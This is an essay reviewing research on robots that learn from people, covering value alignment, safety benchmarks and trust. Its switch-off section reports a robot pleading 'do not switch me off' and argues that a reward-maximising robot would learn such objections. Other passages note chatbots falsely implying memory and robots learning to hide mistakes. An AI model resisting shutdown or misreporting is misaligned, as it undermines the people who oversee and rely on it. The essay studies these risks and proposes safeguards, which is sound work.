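A robot can learn from live interactions without exposing people to its mistakes if someone checks its actions first. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two primary schools. Children aged 8 to 10 played a touchscreen game in which they kept animals alive by working out what each one eats. A small humanoid robot could give them hints, encourage them or remind them of the rules.

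A psychology PhD student supervised the robot from a tablet. At first she chose all its actions. The robot learned from her choices as she made them and began to suggest actions. She could approve a suggestion, cancel it or choose a different action. If she did nothing, the robot carried out its suggestion after a short delay. The robot had to choose among 655 actions using 210 measurements, such as the distances between the animals.

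The experiment had three groups of 25 children. One group played with the robot while it was learning under supervision. Another played with the robot running the finished policy without a supervisor, and the third had a robot that gave only the initial instructions.

After just over three hours of teaching, the robot had learned when to act. After a child fed an animal, for example, it waited about as long as the supervisor had before congratulating or encouraging the child. It used some actions more often than she did and others less often. Children in both groups with an active robot tried more correct pairings of animals and food than those with the passive robot. The supervised group also kept the animals alive longer, and the group with the finished policy showed a similar but less certain improvement. *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (Senft, 2018), a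 thesis on the same work, reports improvements of 10 to 30% in the game measures.

However, the children did not learn more about food chains. On average they gained 12% of the marks still available with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the finished policy, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

Even as the robot improved, the supervisor corrected it about as often as she had at the beginning, although she said that the work became easier. Early on, the robot made so many suggestions that she cancelled them all to avoid the bad ones. A cancelled suggestion was therefore not always wrong, which makes this feedback harder to learn from.

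This policy has the best evidence of working with people among those described here, because the researchers tested it on 25 children who had not taken part in its training. But they used only one supervisor and did not compare the policy with a random or hand-written one, so some of the benefit might come from the robot being more active.

The experiment also does not show that the supervisor had to be in the room. She sat out of the children's sight and used a tablet, so she might have done the same job through a camera. A recording could not have replaced the children, who sometimes waited on purpose or played frantically. Their responses to the robot's hints became part of its training data.

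### Later robots that learned on site

According to Bettosi and colleagues, Winkle and colleagues later used a similar live-learning approach for exercise sessions in a 2020 study. Training on real interactions improved the robot's behaviour, but the robot had trouble with timing, which Senft and colleagues' robot had learned well.

*Learning on the job*, by the L-CAS robotics group at the University of Lincoln, describes a museum guide robot called Lindsey that learns without a supervisor. Lindsey starts with a programmed policy and updates it during tours, using visitors' engagement as the reward. This lets the robot learn from real visitors' reactions, but it can learn the wrong thing if engagement is a poor measure of a good tour. In the classroom study, children who did more in the game did not learn more from it.

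## What a body adds to alignment and what it takes away

Alignment is the degree to which a system acts in ways that the people it serves and affects intend and would accept. A museum robot that keeps visitors engaged but gives a poor tour falls short of this. A body gives a robot more ways to find out what people intend, but also more ways to harm people, including those who never taught it anything.

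### Learning priorities during a task

Face-to-face teaching lets people show a preference when it comes up. Someone may never think to tell a robot not to stack plates on the blue mug, but they will move the plate as soon as the robot puts it there. People can also correct a bad plan while the robot is carrying it out, for example by pushing its arm. If the robot shows what it has understood, they can base their next correction on that.

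*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes this exchange mathematically. In its model, people choose actions partly for what the robot will learn from them, and the robot allows for this when it interprets those actions. Suppose someone walks past a nearby upper shelf to put a mug on a lower one. A robot that expects a lesson can infer that the lower shelf matters. If the person was not trying to teach, the robot may read too much into the choice.

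*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested two-way communication in a game with 135 participants. Each participant commanded three robot scouts that had to find a safe route across an unknown map. On the way, the scouts could save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore more of the map or collect resources. The researchers gave each participant weights for these four goals, adding up to 1. The scouts did not know the weights and started with 0.25 for each. In every round they proposed three moves, and the participant accepted or rejected each one.

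The scouts assumed that people are more likely to accept a move that serves their goals:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × gain))

The gain is the sum, over the four goals, of each weight multiplied by the difference the move would make to that goal. The constant *b* sets how consistently people pick the better option. After each answer, the scouts adjusted every weight:

new weight = old weight + step size × (answer − P(accept)) × difference the move makes to that goal

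The answer is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Suppose a move saves one unit of time but gives up one unit of resources. With equal weights the gain is 0, so the scouts predict a 50% chance that the participant will accept. If the participant accepts and the step size is 0.1, the weight for time rises to 0.30 and the weight for resources falls to 0.20. The full method also takes into account what the participant could have answered instead, assuming they chose the most instructive reply.

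The study had three groups of 45 participants. One group saw only the proposals, the second also saw a short reason for each, and the third saw those reasons plus the costs and the scouts' current priorities. Yuan and colleagues compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one using Kendall's τ, on which guessing averages 0. τ was 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with short ones and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving ties aside, 0.5 means about three quarters of the pairs of goals were in the right order.

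The scouts used the same learning rule in every group, so the explanations must have improved the participants' answers. Full explanations did not reliably improve answers more than short ones, but they did help people work out what the scouts had learned. Without explanations, people understood the scouts' priorities no better at the end of the game than at the beginning. This counts against the idea that people can tell what a robot has learned just by watching it.

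The game ran in a web browser because of the pandemic, so the scouts had no physical bodies. The experiment therefore supports the use of feedback and explanation during a task, whether or not the robot has a body. The researchers also gave participants the weights to work from. People at home often have to discover their own priorities, and may change them when they see the result.

Later work has not filled this gap. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, 2024) describes a robot that infers a person's values while they work together. Adapting in real time improved people's trust and their view of the robot's performance when the robot started without a good estimate of their values, so a robot that starts with a good estimate has less to gain from learning on the spot. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, concludes that researchers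 do not yet have a good understanding of how continuing interaction affects alignment. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), no benchmark yet scores how well physical robots fulfil real users' intentions across several sessions.

### Harm, and whose wishes count

Yuan and colleagues' scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake. A kitchen robot has no such guarantee, and if it underestimates how much someone cares about keeping a knife away from a toddler, the child may be hurt before anyone corrects the robot.

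The person at risk may also not be the person giving instructions. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from ASIMOV, Google DeepMind's collection of safety questions for the models that direct robots. A recycling robot is sorting rubbish while a young child watches, and someone tells it to ignore the child and crush the rubbish with its gripper. If the robot obeyed, it would do what the speaker intended, but the child's parents would be unlikely to accept it.

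Ordinary disagreements are harder because neither side is clearly wrong. Suppose one person wants the robot to carry mugs at 0.30 m above the table and another prefers 0.60 m. If the robot minimises its squared error over all their corrections, it settles on the average. When the first person is at home more and gives nine of the ten corrections, that average is

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.33 m

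The robot's learned behavior mostly reflects who was in the room. Counting each person once would give 0.45 m, which may suit nobody. A bedridden relative who never corrects the robot has no influence under either rule. Remote teaching has a similar problem because a professional operator doesn't live in the home, but the company can at least choose whom to consult.

A robot can also learn to please the person in front of it. In the scout game, participants rated how satisfied they were with the explanations, and the software used these ratings to choose later ones. This could make explanations clearer, but it could also favour reassuring explanations over those that reveal a misunderstanding. Yuan and colleagues did not report such a bias. A robot that depends on smiles or praise has the same incentive to hide a mistake. One check would be to ask people again after they have seen the consequences.

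### Switching off a robot that objects

Switching a robot off is the simplest correction, but it only works if people are willing to do it. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid. The participants planned a week's activities with Nao and answered its questions, while a hidden experimenter controlled the robot. It joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others.

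A voice over a loudspeaker then told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In about half the sessions, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. When it objected, 13 of 43 people left it on, compared with 1 of 42 when it stayed silent. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, but with 43 people, the true share who would leave the robot on when it objects could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

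People who did switch the robot off hesitated for 10.0 seconds on average if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not. They hesitated longest, for an average of 14.4 seconds, when a robot that had kept to the task suddenly pleaded with them. When the robot pleaded after a friendly conversation, they hesitated for only 6.2 seconds on average. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea was more confusing from a robot that had seemed like a machine.

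The friendly style did not significantly change how many people left the robot on, but it made people like the robot more. Those who liked it more felt more stress afterwards.

Some participants said they felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong, so the result doesn't measure compassion alone. It also depends on the wording, because the loudspeaker offered a choice and leaving the robot on would do no harm. In an earlier experiment that Horstmann and colleagues describe, every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. A clear rule about when to switch a robot off might overcome much of the reluctance.

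The experiment did not test a robot on a screen or a voice alone, so it cannot show how much the body contributed. It does show that a few scripted words can interfere with human control, even though the robot felt no fear.

A learning robot might discover by itself that it can object to being switched off. Suppose its reward is one point per minute of interaction, and a session could continue for another ten minutes. At the rates in this experiment, staying silent would earn it about 0.2 points on average, and objecting would earn about 3.0. An algorithm that maximises total reward would learn to object. Designers can avoid this by not rewarding the robot for time spent switched on, and by excluding what happens at the off switch from its training.

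### From a safe answer to a safe movement

Many robots now take their plans from language models, which already have some training in refusing harmful requests. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested whether that training is enough. They used no physical robot in the test, but told four chatbots from December 2023 to imagine they controlled one with arms and a vision system. The chatbots then rated a list of tasks, including 31 harmful ones, as acceptable or unacceptable and as feasible or impossible.

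| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

Rating a harmful task acceptable is more serious than rating it feasible. A robot could take someone's wheelchair away, so a model that rates the task feasible may be right, and that rating doesn't show that the model would carry out the task. Azeem and colleagues still count a feasible rating as a failure because they want the system to treat harmful tasks as outside its abilities.

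All four chatbots accepted one harmful task, taking a mobility aid away from its user without permission. They all rejected "sexual predation" when it was named, but two accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. A robot is rarely given a harmful task by name. It gets an instruction about objects and places, so it has to recognise the harm from the description.

A body also gives a robot new ways to express prejudice. In another test, Azeem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which facial expression a robot should show to different people. It chose sadness for people who were blind or paralysed, and happiness or surprise for most others. A robot using these answers would greet a blind or paralysed person with a look of pity.

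King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model tested in a study published in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The chatbots tested are now almost three years old, so the results are weak evidence about current models. Deliberate misuse remains a concern with any model that directs a robot, because attackers have already bypassed the safeguards of commercial robots.

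The ASIMOV benchmark includes images as well as written task lists. Sermanet and colleagues started with ordinary pictures from homes and offices. One model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote a situation and several instructions for the picture, and people voted on which instructions were undesirable. Other questions came from hospital injury reports.

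The model being tested judges whether an instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with people. Sermanet and colleagues also gave models a "constitution", a list of written rules to consult. The best score, 84.3%, came with rules that a model had generated from the data. Scores were lower with rules written by people or with no rules.

That leaves disagreement on about one question in six. The questions concentrate on hazards that rarely arise on an ordinary day, so this does not mean that a robot would act dangerously one time in six. Some disagreements may also be about taste, since people differ over what is desirable. Sermanet and colleagues recommend adapting the rules to local law and culture instead of using one constitution everywhere.

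In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (July 2026), Parada introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which comes closer to action than the earlier tests because it tests the model that plans a robot's work. The planner has to refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain. Parada gives no scores for this benchmark, so the 84.3% on the original questions does not show how well the new planner does on it. Google's own results, reported in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, include significant gains by that planner in following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

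A planner may give the right answer too late. If a robot's hand moves at 0.5 metres per second and the planner needs two seconds to recognise a hazard, the hand travels a metre in that time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes one benchmark that keeps the simulated world moving while the model computes its response, and another that tests models on when to intervene in events shown on video. Neither measures the whole sequence on a physical robot, from detecting a hazard to stopping the arm.

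A robot must be able to carry out its decisions. In the November 2026 tests of general models directing a simulated humanoid, seven of the nine models broke a dish after being warned that it was fragile. They may have given the warning too little weight, or they may have understood it but lacked the control to grip gently. The remedy depends on the cause, since better grasping would not help a robot that ignores warnings.

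### Would a vulnerable body make a robot care?

Learning what people want is also different from being disposed to act on it. Yuan and colleagues designed their scouts to always plan according to their understanding of the commander's weights, so the scouts had to learn only the weights. A fraudster may understand a victim's wishes very well, so a better estimate of what people want does not by itself make a system safer.

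Man and Damasio (2019) and Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) have argued that vulnerability could give machines a reason to care about harm. In their view, living things care about what happens because their bodies can fail. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and tissues within certain limits, so some events are good or bad for them. A machine with nothing to lose can label an injury as bad, but the label has no further significance for it. If the machine had a body it needed to protect, they argue, it might come to understand harm from its own case and extend that understanding to others.

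The last step is the weak one. Suppose a robot chooses the action with the lowest cost, where

cost = damage to itself + w × damage to others

and *w* is how much it cares about others. A hot pan is falling towards a child. Catching it would do 4 units of damage to the robot's soft hand, and letting it fall would do 10 units of damage to the child. The robot catches the pan only if 10w is greater than 4, so *w* must be above 0.4. A robot with a hand that cannot burn would catch it for any *w* above zero.

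Vulnerability adds the first term to the formula but does not determine *w*. A vulnerable robot is less willing to help than an invulnerable one with the same concern for others. Isaac Asimov had already written about this conflict in "Runaround", a story that Sermanet and colleagues retell. In it, a robot circles a pool of fuel because an order sends it forward and the need to protect itself drives it back.

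Vulnerability could plausibly improve the robot's estimate of how much damage the child would suffer from harms that the two bodies share, such as burns. It would help less with humiliation or grief. A more accurate estimate changes the robot's choice only if *w* is above zero, so vulnerability could help the robot predict harm without necessarily making it care about the child.

Another reply is that a vulnerable robot would learn to look after people because it would depend on them for power and repairs. This could make the robot helpful, but perhaps only towards people who are useful to it, and only while it needs them. Vulnerability also does not guarantee concern for others, since all humans have vulnerable bodies but differ widely in how much they care about strangers.

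None of the robots in these studies learned to protect a vulnerable body, so the results cannot show whether having one would make a robot more likely to help people. An experiment could test this by training one robot whose body can suffer lasting damage and another whose body cannot, without rewarding either for protecting people. Both would then face new situations in which helping someone could damage the robot and would bring it no benefit. The idea would gain support if the vulnerable robot helped more often than the other, but if it backed away, it would have learned to protect itself.

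The test should also include switching the robot off. A robot that learns to preserve itself has a reason to resist this. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, some participants left a robot on when it objected, even though it had not learned to preserve itself.

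## Trust in robots that are physically present

People can comply with a robot's request without trusting the robot. For example, they may leave it switched on because it pleads with them, or do what it asks out of politeness or curiosity. Researchers usually measure stated trust with questionnaires on topics such as how reliable the robot seems. Stated trust and compliance can both be high even if the robot is often wrong. Trust is calibrated only if people rely on the robot as much as its actual reliability warrants.

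Suppose a robot is putting away 100 mugs, each of which belongs in one of two cupboards. It suggests a cupboard for each mug and is right 70% of the time. Its owner accepts 95% of the suggestions and picks the other cupboard for the rest. The table compares this owner with one who accepts 70%.

| How the owner decides | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Mugs in the right cupboard |
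|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 95%, at random | 66.5 | 28.5 | 68 |
| Accepts 95%, rejecting only wrong ones | 70 | 25 | 75 |
| Accepts 70%, at random | 49 | 21 | 58 |
| Accepts 70%, rejecting only wrong ones | 70 | 0 | 100 |

If 70 of a robot's 100 suggestions are right, an owner who accepts 95 of them will accept at least 25 wrong ones, however good their judgement. But accepting 70 at random, to match the robot's record, is worse than accepting all of them. Trusting the robot less helps only if the owner can tell which suggestions are likely to be wrong, not just how many.

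Whether to let a robot act unchecked also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Say the robot is right 70% of the time, and the owner gains 1 unit from a correct action and loses *c* units from a mistake. Letting it act unchecked is then worthwhile only if 0.7 is greater than 0.3*c*, so *c* must be below about 2.3. That may be true of putting a mug in the wrong cupboard, but not of breaking it.

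### Requests from a robot in the room

In an experiment published in 2011, people did simple book-moving tasks with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. They readily greeted and cooperated with it in both cases. When it made an unusual request, to throw books away, they were more likely to comply if it was in the room. They also gave the robot in the room more personal space.

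The robot was the same in both conditions, so its appearance cannot explain the difference. People still complied less than in person when another version of the video added three-dimensional information to make the robot's gestures clearer, so confusion about where it was pointing is an unlikely explanation. However, the experiment cannot show whether people trusted the robot to have a good reason or just found it harder to refuse in person.

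The result fits Li's finding that robots are generally more persuasive when they are physically present. It also fits the 2008 health experiment by Kiesler and colleagues, in which people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after advice from a robot in the room than after the same advice from a robot on video or an on-screen agent. However, they told the robot in the room less about their health, so physical presence can make people more likely to follow a robot's advice without making them confide in it more.

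Kidd and Breazeal (2004), in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, suggested that a robot's presence or closeness could affect how credible people find its information. If so, people may trust a robot more when it is nearby, even though being nearby doesn't make its information more accurate.

### Following a robot that has already gone wrong

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on trusting a robot too much. A robot guided people through a building one at a time, and it guided half of them badly. Artificial smoke and a fire alarm then made it seem that there was a fire, and each person had to decide whether to follow the robot. All 26 did, including the 13 who had just seen it perform poorly. Because that group had only 13 people, the true share who would follow a robot that had guided them badly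 could be as low as about 75%, which is still high.

The researchers also ran smaller trials with other kinds of failure. Bioscience Technology's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) reports that, of the 42 participants across all the trials, 37 followed the robot's instructions, 2 waited with it and 3 left through the marked emergency exit. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 in the smaller trials did. Wagner, one of the researchers, said in World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) that it might now be more important to ask how to stop people from trusting these robots too much.

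Following the robot may have been reasonable. Suppose someone starts out trusting the robot as much as if they had seen it succeed nine times and fail once, so they expect it to be right 90% of the time. One more failure lowers this to 9 out of 11, or 82%, which may still seem better than their own guess in a smoky building. But they could also have gone back the way they came in.

The experiment did not include a robot on a screen to compare with the physical one. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that people did not follow a faulty robot in the group's earlier studies, which used virtual environments. Either the robot's physical presence or the smoke may explain the difference. The paper suggests that people may trust a robot more when they feel in danger, partly because they can shift responsibility onto it.

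Later studies found that people do not always follow a robot in an evacuation. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, cites another group's test in which only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot. In his own group's virtual experiment, more people followed a robot that led them all the way to the exit than followed a series of robots that each pointed to the next. According to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), when a simulated robot went one way and a crowd ran the other, most people followed the crowd, an option that people in the 2016 experiment did not have.

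Wagner argues that researchers should check simulated evacuations against real ones, because frightened people behave differently. The 2023 paper describes physical trials, with nearly 70 people so far, in which a smoke alarm goes off without warning. The trials measure how long people take to respond and how far they stay from the robot, which could reveal hesitation that a count of followers would miss. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, used video of 14 people in a physical evacuation to predict where evacuees would move next.

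### Trusting machines and trusting people

People might follow a robot simply because they tend to follow anyone who seems to know the way. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies that compared people's responses to a human partner and to an artificial one that performed equally well. The artificial partners included robots, chatbots and virtual humans. A meta-analysis of 146 of the studies found no significant difference in how much people said they trusted their partner or how much they relied on that partner under uncertainty. The evidence for no difference was strong for reliance but ambiguous for stated trust, where results also varied widely between studies.

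People found artificial partners less competent and less likeable than human ones. They were also less considerate towards the artificial partners, for example making less effort to adapt to their perspective in joint tasks. This could matter for teaching, because a good demonstration depends on the teacher considering what the robot can perceive.

Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 results from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human employees. Customers tended to rate the automated agents lower, but chose them and bought from them about as readily. What people say about trusting a machine may therefore poorly predict whether they will rely on it.

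Both analyses compare machines with people, so neither isolates the effect of having a body. Gelbrich and colleagues separate their results by type of machine, but the machines also do different jobs, such as a robot that serves coffee and an algorithm that decides on loans.

### The same language model in a robot and a chatbot

A closer comparison uses the same language model in a robot and a chatbot. In *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024) had 38 university students do therapy exercises at home for 15 days. Fourteen used a small crocheted robot called Blossom, 12 used a chatbot and 12 filled in worksheets. The robot and the chatbot both ran GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and students typed their answers to both. The exercises were compulsory for the first eight days and optional after that.

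| | Robot | Chatbot | Worksheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average anxiety score before the exercises, at the start | 66.4 | 46.8 | 59.9 |
| Compulsory days on which anxiety fell significantly during the session | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Anxiety after a session compared with worksheets, adjusted for anxiety before it | −6.3 | −6.7 | |
| Average number of optional days used, out of 7 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 |

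After adjustment for starting anxiety, the robot and the chatbot did about equally well, although the second row seems to favour the robot. The chatbot group was much less anxious at the start, so its scores had less room to fall. Students used the chatbot on more of the optional days, but the difference could be due to chance. On a broader measure of distress over the whole study, the worksheet group improved by 17.8 points and the robot group by 8.8, while the chatbot group showed no significant change. These results do not show that a body makes the exercises more effective.

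The study had no trust questionnaire, but a second analysis, *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025), looked at how much students confided in the robot and the chatbot. Assistants coded the transcripts of the 26 students in these two groups. From the first day to the last, the share of answers that revealed personal opinions, judgements or emotions rose from 27% to 42% with the robot and fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot. The share that showed active engagement rose from 84% to 90% with the robot and fell from 79% to 69% with the chatbot. Both differences in trend were statistically significant.

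If the robot's advantage came only from novelty, it should have shrunk as people got used to the robot, but it grew. However, two weeks is a short time, and students who used the robot said they had felt nervous on the first day, which may have made their early answers more guarded. Novelty can also be a disadvantage. In an earlier experiment, people remembered less of a conversation with a physical robot than with a virtual one, possibly because the physical robot distracted them.

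A larger problem is that Blossom read its replies aloud while the chatbot only displayed text, so the students may have opened up because of the voice rather than the robot's physical presence. Giving the chatbot the same voice would test this.

Human likeness is a less likely explanation, because Blossom looks more like a toy animal than a person, and one student compared it to "a friend or a pet". Human likeness may still affect how much people like a machine. In Zhou and colleagues' analysis, people liked artificial partners less than human ones when the two looked different, but not significantly less when they looked alike.

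People can confide in a robot and still misjudge its abilities. Both the robot and the chatbot sometimes falsely implied that they remembered earlier sessions, and some students in each group believed them.

### How trust affects what the robot learns

A teacher's trust in a robot affects how often they check its work, and so which mistakes they correct. Suppose a robot gets 30 of 100 actions wrong. A teacher who trusts it too much and checks only a fifth of the actions will correct about 6 mistakes and miss 24. If the software treats every uncorrected action as a good example, about a quarter of the 94 actions it adds to the training data will be wrong.

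A teacher who trusts the robot too little might correct all 30 mistakes but also interrupt half of the 70 good actions. That makes 65 interventions, 35 of them needless. The needless ones waste the teacher's time, and they can make the training data less consistent if the teacher does the task differently from the robot. Software that treats every intervention as a sign of failure would also learn to avoid good actions.

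Both habits can be self-reinforcing. A teacher who always steps in never finds out that the robot would have succeeded, so they may keep interrupting it after it has improved. A teacher who rarely watches the robot may not notice its mistakes until something breaks.

Distrust can also reduce feedback. People who doubt a robot's skill may correct it more often, but they may not bother if they also doubt that it can respond to a correction. This was true of the participant in Stiber and colleagues' experiment who had not planned to report an error.

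The robot in that experiment did not learn, so the experiment could not measure how people's trust changes a robot's policy. Bhat's work measured how a robot's learning affects people's trust in it.

A robot's physical presence could make a teacher either less or more likely to intervene. If people find it harder to refuse a robot beside them, they may also be more reluctant to overrule it. But a moving arm could hit someone standing next to it, which gives them a reason to step in early that a remote operator doesn't have.

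The robot also depends on its teacher for honest feedback. Diana, Hortensius and Kret (2025), in *Can Robots Trust Us?*, had people play a coin-toss game in which they could cheat a human, a machine-like robot or a humanoid avatar on a screen. In preliminary results, 200 European participants were more honest with the human than with the artificial partners, while 75 Japanese participants were about equally dishonest with all three. The game did not involve teaching, but the results give some reason to doubt that a physical body is enough to make people honest with a robot.

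### Showing when the robot might be wrong

A teacher can more easily choose which actions to check if the robot shows how certain it is. Suppose a robot gets 70 of 100 actions right. It shows a green light for the 60 actions it is more certain about and a yellow light for the other 40. It is right in 57 of the green cases but only 13 of the yellow ones. A teacher who checks only the yellow cases will catch 27 of the 30 mistakes. Checking 40 actions at random would catch about 12.

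This works only if the light is accurate. If the robot were right 70% of the time under either colour, checking the yellow cases would again catch about 12 mistakes, but the teacher might wrongly feel safe ignoring the green ones. More precisely, a robot's confidence is calibrated if

P(right, given a stated confidence of c) = c

so that it is right in 9 out of 10 of the cases where it claims to be 90% sure.

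*The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (2021) describes a robot with similar lights. People carried a table 12 times with another person and then 12 times with the robot. A green light meant all was well, and a yellow light meant the robot was in a possibly dangerous position. When the robot steered away from an obstacle, its screen turned red and showed a warning. These signals reflected the robot's surroundings, not its confidence, and a person in the same room could check them by looking at the obstacle.

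A robot can recover people's trust after a mistake by apologising or giving them relevant information. In research on evacuation robots, it helped to repair trust if the robot told people something useful about the situation when they had to decide whether to follow it. If the information is true, it also helps them choose. An apology may make people more willing to follow the robot even if the robot is just as likely to make another mistake.

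A body gives a robot more ways to show its state, but also to mislead people. Kian and colleagues had Blossom move its head up and down, as if breathing, to show that it was attentive while it waited for an answer. The movement looked the same whether or not the language model had interpreted the previous answer correctly. The random gaze in Vollmer and colleagues' experiment was misleading in the same way.

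Watching the robot's attempts gives more direct evidence of its ability, but people may see only a few and remember the most dramatic. A count, such as 14 successes in the last 20 attempts at this task, would help correct for that. The robot could show this count on a screen, so a remote teacher could use it just as well.
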